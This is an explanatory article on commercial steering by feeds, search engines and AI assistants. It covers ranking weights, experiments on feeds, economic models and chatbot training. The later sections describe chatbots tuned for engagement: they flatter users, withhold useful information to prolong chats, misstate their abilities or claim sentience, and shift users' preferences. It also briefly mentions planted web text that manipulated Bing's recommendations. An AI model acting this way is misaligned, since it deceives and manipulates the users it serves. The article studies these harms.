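# How recommender systems and AI assistants can steer users for engagement, traffic or advertising revenue

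## What steering means and why it can pay

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as posts, videos, products or links, for a particular user. Most people encounter it in one of three forms. A ranked feed, like the ones on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, is a stream of posts or videos selected without a specific request from the user. A search engine takes a query and returns an ordered list of links. An AI assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model (software trained on a large amount of text to write more text), and it answers in prose, often after searching the web. To search, it typically turns the question into a query, fetches the documents that match best, sometimes reorders them, and has the model write an answer from them.

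All three omit almost everything they could have shown, but they differ in how many of the alternatives the user can see. Someone with a page of ten links can compare them, while someone who asks an assistant for a hotel in Lisbon may get a single name and a paragraph of reasons, without seeing the hotels it left out.

The owners of these systems make money in four main ways. Subscribers pay a regular fee. Advertisers pay for their ads, usually per thousand showings or per click. Sellers pay a commission on each purchase or booking that starts from a recommendation. Owners can also send users to their other businesses, where the extra visits earn money in one of the first three ways. For example, a search engine company may also run a map service, a video site or a flight-booking page.

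Most owners mix these. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) surveyed companies' public documents as of May 2026. It found that Google was placing ads above, below and, in some markets, inside its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Meta was using people's conversations with its AI to personalize the ads and posts they saw on its other apps. Perplexity, an AI search company, let Americans buy products without leaving its service and stated that advertisers could not pay for a place among its related products. OpenAI reported on August 31, 2026 that advertising in ChatGPT was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) gives that figure as a reason to study how assistants make their money.

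### A definition that an auditor could test

Earning money from a recommendation is not yet steering. Steering is a change in what a system recommends that serves a commercial interest and would not have occurred without it. The second half of that definition is a claim about cause, and Qiu and Mei, who call the same thing commercial influence, write it as a difference between two probabilities:

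effect = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences and c is the context, such as the conversation so far. The symbol π is the commercial intervention, such as a paid placement, a ranking bonus or an instruction to the model, and ∅ means no intervention. The first term is the probability that the system recommends x with the intervention, and the second is the probability that it recommends x without it. If an assistant names a hotel in 30 of 100 runs of the same question, and in 45 of 100 once the hotel has a deal with the assistant's owner, the effect is 15 percentage points.

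The "do" comes from the statistics of causation. It means somebody switches the intervention on or off and holds everything else fixed. Comparing hotels that pay with hotels that don't would be misleading, because big chains may pay more often and also be more popular.

A sponsored recommendation, in which the seller of the recommended item pays the system's owner, may involve no steering. If the assistant would have recommended the same hotel without payment, the difference is zero. The formula also doesn't measure harm. Qiu and Mei grant that people short of time may benefit when a system brings up a relevant product, and they see the difficulty as distinguishing that kind of help from advice with a conflict of interest.

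In practice, the second probability is harder to estimate because outsiders rarely see a system with the commercial part switched off. Language models also give different answers to the same question, and small changes to the question's wording shift them further, so the baseline is a spread of answers. If a feed's owner has tuned it for engagement (measured activity such as clicks and watch time) from the start, there may be no untuned version to compare it with, and an auditor has to choose a substitute, such as the same posts in chronological order.

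Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers by what the intervention changes. In the first tier, the product mention, a brand appears in the answer, either in a labelled box or in the prose, and an auditor can find it by looking for the name.

In the second tier, the intervention changes the framing of the answer, which indirectly benefits the sponsor's product. In one of the paper's examples, a person who asks about fatigue hears about vitamin deficiency instead of changes in daily habits because supplement makers have paid. Suppose the assistant talks about supplements in half of its answers and about sleep in the other half, and names one vitamin brand in 40% of the supplement answers. The brand then appears in 20% of all answers. If the payment raises the share of supplement answers to 80%, the brand appears in 32% of all answers, even though the assistant still names it in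 40% of the supplement answers. Every sentence in an answer may be true, and none is an advertisement that anyone could label.

In the third tier, the system redirects action through the links it suggests, the follow-up questions it offers and the outside services it calls. This matters most for assistants that act for the user. A search engine that demotes a rival still lists it further down the page, but an assistant that searches for rooms only on Expedia leaves out every hotel that only Booking.com lists.

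The fourth tier is shaping users' preferences over many conversations, for instance by repeatedly favouring the same brands or by storing an association with a brand in the assistant's memory of the user. Users may have no single answer to complain about, and detecting the effect would take a study that follows people over time.

There is much less evidence for the later tiers of this scale. Qiu and Mei place the advertising in major deployed assistants almost entirely in the first tier, and they regard much of the work on the other three as proof of concept. One of their few deployed examples of the third tier is Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions, which the company has reportedly phased out. For the fourth, they cite related research on persuasion but little direct evidence that anyone is doing it for money.

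Different parties can cause the same shift in recommendations. In paid advertising, an outside company pays the system's owner. In self-preferencing, the owner favours its own products, platforms or content, with no need for outside payment. In third-party manipulation, somebody plants text in web pages, product descriptions or prompts to sway the system without the owner's cooperation. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr in which doctored web content made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a chosen camera. A user might not be able to tell these cases apart, but paid advertising calls for disclosure, self-preferencing for competition law, and manipulation for better security. A promise to carry no ads does not prevent third-party manipulation. The rest of this section is about the owner's financial motive, which is present only in the first two cases.

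### Two hotels

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant where to stay. After the price of the room, hotel A is worth 100 to her and hotel B is worth 90. Hotel A pays the assistant's owner a commission of 2 on a booking, and hotel B pays 12. If the assistant sends her to B instead of A, the owner earns 10 more and she is 10 worse off.

But she may notice the steering, or just have a duller stay than she hoped for, and take her questions elsewhere. Suppose her custom over the coming years is worth 200 to the owner. If steering adds a probability p of losing her, the expected loss is 200 × p, which is less than the gain of 10 when p is below 5%. In general, steering pays when the difference in commission is larger than the added chance of losing the customer multiplied by what the customer is worth.

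The traveller's loss of 10 matters to the owner only if it makes her leave, which may not happen often. She stays in one hotel and never learns what the other would have been like, and a hotel worth 90 is still decent. Recommending a much worse hotel would be riskier, so the owner has more reason to make small distortions that a customer can't easily detect.

Competition between assistants changes p, the chance of losing her. If she can easily open a rival assistant and habitually checks it, p might be 8%. The expected loss is then 16, and the owner does better recommending hotel A. But if the hotels bid against each other for the recommendation and B raises its commission to 30, the gain from steering rises to 28 and the break-even chance rises to 14%.

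Customers' trust can both encourage and deter steering. A traveller who trusts the assistant doesn't check its answers, which lowers p and makes steering more tempting. But a scandal would reach other customers too. Suppose one steered answer in 10,000 ends up in a newspaper and 1,000 customers worth 200 each leave as a result. That adds an expected cost of 20 to every steered answer, twice what the owner gains from it. An owner with a reputation to lose may therefore stay honest even if no individual customer would ever notice the steering, as long as an outsider can find out.

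A subscription makes a customer worth more to the owner. If she pays a monthly fee and is worth 600, the break-even chance falls from 5% to about 1.7%. For a user who pays nothing and is worth 40, it is 25%, so by this calculation the owner has most to gain from steering people on the free plan. The owner still has a motive to steer subscribers as long as hotel B pays more than hotel A. That motive disappears only if the owner takes no money from the hotels or takes the same amount from both.

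The same calculation applies to self-preferencing, where hotel B is the owner's property and the 12 is its profit on the room. No one at the company has to do this calculation. Software that adjusts its ranking to raise revenue per answer can gradually come to favor hotel B, especially when the loss of customers shows up in the data months later.

### What the economic models add

In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the paper that introduced Google's prototype, Brin and Page (1998) predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". The prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, and they doubted that a company selling phone ads could justify that result to its advertisers.

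Brin and Page described two cases from the market. OpenText, a search engine, had reportedly sold companies the top place in the results for particular queries. There was an uproar, and by the time they wrote, OpenText was no longer a serious competitor. In the second case, a major search engine did not return a large airline's home page when somebody searched for the airline's name, and the airline had bought an expensive ad tied to that query. This case is only suggestive, because Brin and Page could not show that the omission was deliberate and were promoting a rival engine, Google, which later sold ads beside its own results. They expected the market to punish the open sale of places but to tolerate milder bias, such as a small bonus for "friendly" companies and a small penalty for competitors, because even experts find search engines hard to evaluate. In the terms of the hotel example,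 the small bonus has a low p, compared with OpenText's high one.

About ten years later, *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) presented an economic model of when an intermediary that knows what its customers want would send them somewhere else first. In the model, each customer prefers one of two shops but can't tell which it is before going in. The intermediary knows, and it sends some customers straight to the shop they prefer and the rest to the other shop first. The diverted customers still get to their preferred shop after an extra visit, and the intermediary earns something on every visit to either shop.

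In an example with invented numbers, each of 100 customers values a visit to their favourite shop at 10 and a visit to the other shop at 4, and their costs per visit are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Without diversion, all 100 visit their favourite shop, and the 40 with costs below 4 also visit the other. If the intermediary diverts half of its customers to the other shop first, the trip becomes less worthwhile, and the 20 people with costs above 8 stay at home. But half of the 40 people with costs between 4 and 8 now visit the other shop, which they would otherwise have skipped. The intermediary loses 20 visits to favourite shops and gains 20 visits to the others, so diversion is profitable if the shop a customer wants less pays the intermediary more per visit. Hagiu and Jullien give the example of popular magazines, which earn roughly nothing from their articles and most of their profit from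 advertisements, and whose articles are notoriously hard to find.

This reasoning assumes that customers know how often the intermediary diverts them. If they can't observe this, the intermediary earns more, once they have come, by diverting more of them than it let on. Customers who foresee this will expect the worst directions they would still bother to follow. Hagiu and Jullien conclude that the intermediary itself is better off with a credible public commitment. Someone reading a chatbot's answer is in roughly the same position as a customer who can't observe diversion, so chatbot owners have a selfish reason to make promises about neutrality and let outsiders check them.

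The two economists found that an intermediary may also divert customers to push down shops' prices. A customer who lands in her second-choice shop is harder to sell to, so shops that receive many such customers cut their prices, and lower prices bring more people to the intermediary. The 2009 draft includes a third motive, propping up the less popular shops so that they join at all. The journal version, *Why do intermediaries divert search?* (2011), lists only the trade-off between traffic and revenue per visit and the influence on shops' choices. Diversion can raise total welfare, because customers ignore the shops' profits when they decide how long to look around. But if the shops and their prices are held fixed, consumers are always best off without diversion.

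They also looked for ways to remove the motive to steer. An entry fee weakens the motive, because the intermediary now loses a fee for every customer who stays at home, much as in the hotel example, but it rarely removes it. They found one arrangement that removes it completely, in which the intermediary controls all access to the shops, charges for entry and subsidizes the second visit. Even then, the result depends on how customers' costs are distributed.

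Competition between intermediaries does not reliably prevent diversion. The 2009 draft sketches a case in which diversion disappears because both shops are available everywhere and customers use only one intermediary and regard them all as interchangeable. In a fuller treatment, *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, Hagiu and Jullien (2013) found that competing platforms divert at least as much as a monopolist does, and that they divert more when they compete for advertisers than when they compete for consumers. Diversion does fall as the platforms become closer substitutes. The hotel example leaves out part of this because it treats competition between assistants only as a higher chance of losing the traveller, but the assistants' owners may also compete to attract sellers.

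Steering can also affect how sellers behave. A hotel that can count on being recommended has less reason to try hard, or perhaps more. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) considers an intermediary that owns one of two competing sellers and steers nearly indifferent customers toward it. The paper describes sellers' and customers' interests as conflicting when the best way to please customers is to accept a smaller margin, as in plain price competition, and as congruent when a better offer comes with a higher margin. Interests can be congruent for websites funded by advertising, if better articles please readers and also raise what advertisers will pay per reader.

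Under conflict, bias sends some consumers to the wrong seller, and that seller offers a worse deal because it is sure of its customers. Hotels that compete mainly on price seem to be an example. Under congruence, the favoured seller invests more in quality because it can spread the cost over more customers. Consumers as a whole can then be better off if quality is cheap enough to produce and the sellers are similar enough that a mismatch does little harm.

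In this model, a duty to give objective advice helps consumers under conflict but can backfire under congruence. Requiring the intermediary to send equal numbers of consumers to each seller is ineffective in both cases. The disadvantaged seller also can't pay enough to end the bias. Bias raises the two sellers' combined profit, so the intermediary's side would lose more from stopping than the disadvantaged seller could afford to pay.

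A recommender can give bad advice even when it is also the seller. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) study a monopolist that recommends its own product, whose value buyers learn only by using it. They give conditions under which its personalized recommendations reduce welfare.

### The case that advertising widens access

A serious argument for advertising is that it pays for service to people who would otherwise get none. Ji and colleagues model this for a monopolist that sells access to an AI assistant. The company offers plans that differ in quality, amount of advertising and price. Higher quality requires more computing. Advertising brings in more revenue when the service is better, but it also takes away part of that quality, because a sponsor may pull a recommendation toward a product that fits the user less well, and users who worry about their privacy may tell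 the assistant less.

If the company sells only subscriptions, and people are spread evenly by how much they value quality, it offers nothing useful to the half who value quality least. It could make some money by selling them a cheap, decent plan, but better-paying customers would be tempted to switch to it, and the company would have to cut its other prices to keep them. Advertising revenue can outweigh that loss. In one example, Ji and colleagues assume that a full load of ads spoils 60% of the quality. Under their formulas, about 42% of people are then better off than under pure subscription, including a quarter of the population who go from no useful service to some. The quarter who value quality least still get nothing useful, and the third who value it most are worse off. About 15% of people see no ads but are still worse off, because the plans below theirs have become less attractive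 and the company can charge them more for the same service.

These percentages come from values chosen to illustrate the model, not from estimates for a real company. The authors also assume, without direct evidence, that a better assistant makes its ads more valuable. The gain goes to people whom a pure subscription would have priced out, though they may still pay something, since an ad-supported plan in the model can carry a charge.

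One result suggests that the company may not want its ads to be harmless. If a full load of ads reduced quality by only 40%, other things equal, a third of people would be left without useful service instead of a quarter. Fewer premium customers switch to a plan when ads make it much worse, so the company can offer such plans more widely. But the model doesn't distinguish the harm from biased recommendations from the harm from clearly separate ads, so it can't show whether biased recommendations improve access in any way that separate ads would not.

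Ji and colleagues also examine what a legal limit on advertising would do. In an example where a full load of ads reduces quality by 90%, consumers' total benefit is about 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the full load, 0.042 with a complete ban and 0.032 with no limit. The cap helps most because it leaves enough revenue to pay for quality while sparing users the worst of the ads. But with the values from the first illustration, where a quarter of people still get nothing useful, even a slight limit would lower consumers' total benefit, because the company would cut off some of those who had only just gained a service.

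## How feeds are ranked for engagement

A company that runs a feed with advertising earns more when people scroll for longer, because they see more ads. It can raise its income, without any request from advertisers, by choosing posts that keep people reading, reacting and coming back. The large social media companies do this in broadly the same way.

### From candidates to a score

When someone opens the app, the software gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the person follows, and posts by strangers that look promising. A machine-learning model then predicts how likely this person is to like each candidate, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software combines the predictions into one number:

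score = sum of (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The ranking system sorts candidate posts by score, shows the highest ones and logs what the person does with them. Those logs become training data for the next version of the model. The model learns from past behaviour how likely a person is to take each action, such as liking or replying. People at the company choose how much weight each action gets in the score, and so decide how much a reply counts relative to a like.

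Twitter, now called X, published the weights in its engagement formula in 2023. No major platform had released its formula before, according to *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* (2023), by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan thought the formula was more revealing than the code released with it. Twitter had withheld the trained models, so outsiders could not run the code to find out why a particular tweet had reached a particular user.

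Twitter changed the weights almost immediately. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an early analysis by NYU's CSMaP, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. In the updated list, which Landian News reproduced in *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, a like has a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1, a click through to a profile 12 and a reply 13.5.

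Suppose post A is a friend's photo of a new dog. The model gives this user a 10% chance of liking it and a 0.2% chance of replying. Post B is a taunt about an election, with a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. Counting only these two actions, the scores are:

A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.002 = 0.077

B: 0.5 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.285

Post B ranks above post A, although the user is more than three times as likely to like post A. Replies account for about 95% of B's score, and the formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one.

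Replies are much rarer than likes, so with equal weights they would barely affect the order of posts. The large weight on replies therefore isn't in itself evidence that Twitter wanted quarrels. Its effect depends on which posts people reply to.

Twitter's code also gave money a more direct influence on ranking by multiplying the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 2 to 4. If the person who posted the dog photo subscribed, a factor of 4 would raise its score to 0.308, above the taunt's. This is steering in the strict sense, since the poster's payment changes the order. Narayanan warned against reading the factor as a two- to fourfold gain in audience, because the actual gain depends on how users respond and only Twitter could measure it.

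### What X has published since

X released the code of a newer system in January 2026. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, its central model derives from Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's xAI, and Musk admitted that the algorithm was "dumb" and needed massive improvements. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz-HBI doubted that the release would settle complaints of political favouritism, partly because Grok's role in setting priorities remained unclear. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by Slashdot, a further release in August 2026 included the weights and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger.

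*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial, AI-assisted reading of that code, describes about sixty predictions for each post. Scoring narrows a few thousand candidate posts to 50, of which 35 reach the user. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but a reply now has 5, and copying a post's link has 20. If two people follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises to 20. A predicted report to the moderators has a weight of −234.

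With the ordinary 2026 weights, the taunt still scores higher than the dog photo, but by a smaller margin (0.115 to 0.06). That lead disappears if the user's probability of reporting the taunt is as little as 1 in 4,300 higher than their probability of reporting the photo. The large negative weight on reports led to a rumour that one report cancels 468 likes. According to the walk-through, this is wrong because the formula multiplies the weight by the predicted probability that one viewer will report the post, and doesn't count reports that other people have already made.

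The 2026 formula also rewards posts for holding a user's attention, even if the user takes no deliberate action. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score, so ten seconds add the same amount as an 8% chance of a like. Narayanan saw no term for pausing over a tweet in the 2023 formula and was glad, because such a term promotes trashy posts that people can't help staring at but would never share.

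After computing the sum, the software cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by a quarter. It also lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, to 62.5% of the original for the second post and 43.75% for the third. It can then reorder the ranked posts so that ads appear only beside "brand-safe" ones. Advertisers' interests can therefore change the order of unpaid posts, though the walk-through gives no figure for how often this happens.

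Other platforms have mostly described what their ranking systems predict without giving current weights. Google engineers explained in 2016 how YouTube ranked videos by expected watch time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 report that TikTok's system predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether the user would like it or comment. Most of the experiments below therefore concern X, where researchers can compare the ranked feed with a chronological one. Their results may not apply to a video app.

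### What the ranking changes in a feed

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts that person followed, leaving out ads. Participants then read the tweets in random order and said what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

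Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary). They were also 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.24 more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

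Users said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Those political tweets also expressed the most anger.

The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they reduced it without narrowing the range of views. A real platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well this would work at full scale.

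Later audits found a similar pattern. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the November 2024 American election. A language model operated each account according to a fixed description of a person, including age, location and political views. The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. The accounts could like posts, follow authors and read replies, but they never wrote replies, so angry replies of their own can't explain the toxic posts. X's model may have been applying what it had learned from other people.

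It is hard to say how much of the rightward tilt comes from ranking for engagement, because an owner could add a political preference to the same software. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also found that X promoted conservative posts, and they note that such effects depend on the owner's preferences. But they cite an earlier study that found a rightward tilt when Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, long before Musk bought the company.

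### What happens to the people who use it

Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed used X more. About 82% of them kept up or increased their use, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological one.

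They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all the policy and news questions moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Party loyalty and affective polarization (dislike of the other party relative to one's own) did not change.

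Switching the ranking off had no comparable political effect on people who were already used to it. A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election had also found that a chronological feed reduced engagement but did not change political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such experiments start too late, because users have already followed accounts that the ranked feed showed them, and posts from those accounts also appear in the chronological feed. However, the people in their own experiment who had been using the chronological feed may differ in other ways from those who had been using the ranked one, since they made up only 24% of participants and choosing that feed took some effort.

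The results on polarization do not necessarily contradict Milli and colleagues' finding that ranked tweets made readers feel worse about their opponents, because the two studies measured different things. A person can dislike the other side more just after reading an insulting tweet and return to the usual level of dislike before a survey weeks later.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025 under another title) reports another experiment, which directly varied the amount of hostility in the feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent their feeds to a language model, which checked political posts for eight traits, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it either moved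 posts with at least four of these traits far down a user's feed or added more of them. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

People who saw fewer such posts became 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 0-to-100 scale, and people who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate these shifts to roughly three years of change in American attitudes. Anger while using the feed fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about 5 in the second, but the effect on emotions was gone by the final survey.

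This is good evidence that hostile posts affect readers, but X's own ranking was active in both groups, so it doesn't show how much hostility the ranking adds. Political posts received more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts received no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement might therefore promote hostility mainly by promoting political posts in general.

Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of engagement when they moved the hostile posts lower in the feed. Users in the treated group liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, a relative difference of 16%. In an experiment of this size the gap could be chance, but X's owner would want to know whether it was real before changing the feed for everybody.

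*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, tested five alternative rankings against the platforms' own. It studied 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers, over six months around the 2024 election. Two of the rankings moved up posts with traits such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Another two replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes or were likely to appeal to both parties. The fifth added news from reliable outlets.

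Taken together, the alternatives reduced the researchers' index of affective polarization very slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, while time on X rose by 19 seconds. The researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

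Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform itself changed its ranking, because people would adapt what they post and the change would also reach phones. Their results suggest that a platform can reduce hostility somewhat without losing income, since the alternative rankings kept people on X for longer.

### When an action differs from a wish

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan questioned this approach for online platforms in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, a user has two sets of preferences. With the impulsive "system 1", the user wants the next item now, and with the reflective "system 2", the user considers whether the time is well spent. The platform sees only the behaviour that results from both.

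In a hypothetical example, one feed keeps a user for 20 minutes, which she later considers worth 20 minutes of her time. Another keeps her for 60 minutes, which she later considers worth only 15. The second feed's logged time is three times as long, so a company that relied on the logs to measure engagement would choose it even if it wanted to please her.

More engagement can be good for users in this model. A user may stay longer and be glad she did if the posts become more useful, but she will regret the extra time if they only become harder to put down, and may eventually decide on reflection to delete the app. Return visits are therefore a somewhat better sign than minutes spent that users value the app, though people also return out of habit.

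A feed can fail to match its user's wishes without any greed on the company's part, so not every mismatch is steering. The motive is commercial when a company could correct the mismatch but leaves it alone because the extra minutes users spend on the feed sell ads.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, looked for such a gap in people's general values. They surveyed 715 American X users in the autumn of 2024 about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and independence, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with those that X's ranking promoted. People followed accounts that roughly matched their values, and the ranking then tended to select the posts that matched them less.

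The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch. Likes and reposts mostly agreed with users' values, but replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. When a user argues with a post, the model predicts more arguments from that user, and the formula gives those predictions a high weight.

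The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of these were replies, which would be about 65. They say the explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment. Epstein gave a simpler reason why companies rely on such signals in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026): "Engagement is easy to measure."

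### How good is the defence of engagement?

The same studies also offer some support for engagement ranking. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and Epstein and colleagues found that likes and reposts fit people's values fairly well. Survey answers are also imperfect guides to what people want. People may say they want serious news and then enjoy gossip, and the feed built from stated preferences removed many of the opposing views that citizens might benefit from hearing.

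Studies of YouTube cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had believed that YouTube's recommendations led them there. Some behavior that appears to be caused by an algorithm therefore reflects user demand.

Engagement is a useful signal, but some kinds are better evidence of what a user wants than others. A like is better evidence than a reply, and probably better than ten seconds spent looking at a post. A company that cared only about users' preferences would weight each action by how well it indicates those preferences. X's published weights partly reflect how rare each action is, so an outsider can't tell from them whether X had that aim.

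The second part of the defence is that platforms already correct for the problem. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as "not interested in this tweet", and the 2026 version includes mutes, blocks and reports. Facebook announced in 2019 that it was using surveys to make its feed more personal. X's current code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, though it isn't clear from the published walk-through whether the answers affect the ranking.

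Such signals help most against posts that users actively reject, and do little about a post that someone reads to the end, argues with and wishes they had never seen. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, so engagement remains the main target. A company can train a model to predict the survey answers of people who never took the survey, but it still has to decide how much weight to give those predictions. If it judges each new version of the feed by whether users come back, it will probably use the survey signal only to the extent that this doesn't hurt retention.

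### When the system gains by changing the user

The argument so far has assumed that users' preferences don't change. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell dropped that assumption in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A system that learns to maximize long-term engagement can get more of it by moving users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy.

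Suppose a viewer has a 50% chance of watching any cooking video and a 40% chance of watching any video of a quarrel, but being shown ten quarrels would give her a taste for them and raise that 40% to 70%. Software that considers only the next video keeps showing her cooking, and she watches about 50 of 100 videos. If it shows her only quarrels, she watches about 4 of the first ten and 63 of the other ninety, for a total of 67. Showing quarrels loses one expected view over the first ten videos and makes it up over the next five. Software can learn to do this without any concept of manipulation if its training target counts later views.

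The score that X publishes mostly predicts a user's reaction to one post, so it doesn't directly reward this kind of investment. But companies also test versions of their ranking against each other and keep the ones that retain more users. If one version changes people's tastes in a profitable direction, a company could select it this way without intending that change.

Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate these shifts before they release a system. They train a model of how users' preferences change, use it to predict the effect of a new recommender, and compare that effect with a shift they consider safe, such as the one that would have happened without the recommender. In simulations, a recommender penalized for large departures from the safe shift still obtained engagement. Deciding what counts as safe is the difficult part, because some changes in preferences are usually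 welcome, such as discovering a new hobby through a feed.

The closest field evidence comes from the accounts people followed in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. Of the users who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts that the researchers tracked, against 8.0% of those who stayed. The ranking also changed what users would see with it turned off. Among the smaller number who let the researchers record their feeds at the end, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of those who had switched than in the feeds of those who had stayed.

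That could be a change in taste, or the feed may have introduced people to accounts they would always have liked. The experiment can't separate the two, and it didn't test whether the new follows made these users more profitable for X.

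## How chatbots come to be tuned for engagement

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among posts that other people have written, a chatbot writes its own answers. A company that tunes a chatbot for engagement therefore changes how much the chatbot praises the user, whether it disagrees, and how it ends its answers.

A company can tune a chatbot for engagement in training, by rewarding answers that users liked or that kept them talking. Before release, it can also give different versions of the model to different groups of users (an A/B test) and keep the version that people return to most. After release, it can add features that bring people back, such as notifications and a memory of earlier conversations, or instruct the model to end its answers with a question.

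### One turn of the training loop

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models once they can predict text. The model first imitates good answers written by people or by other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, software scores them using a mix of reward signals, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Real users can't judge every trial answer, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their reactions.

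Suppose a user asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal. One trial answer explains why it would probably fail, and the other says the idea has potential. The first scores 0.8 for quality and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while the second scores 0.6 and has an 80% chance. If the thumbs-up makes up a fifth of the total score and quality the rest, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.64, but if the thumbs-up makes up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The flattering answer wins whenever the thumbs-up makes up more than 40% of the score. Training then makes flattery more likely in other conversations too, even if nobody at the company wants it.

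If a chatbot's training reward depends on whether the user writes back, an answer that withholds something useful can score higher than a complete one. For example, an answer that leaves out a useful tip and hints at it in the last line scores 1 when the user asks for the tip, while the complete answer scores 0 if the user closes the app after reading it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations from people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After a message that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. These are correlations, and people who want a romance with a chatbot may talk to it for longer anyway.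 Such a reward might still encourage these kinds of messages, because a reward model also learns from correlations.

Some ways of keeping a conversation going are harmless or even good. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) found that users tended to write longer and more exploratory replies after a chatbot's curious questions than after its other questions. A reward based only on whether the user continued is the same whether the user was curious or infatuated.

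### Chai's experiment with conversation length

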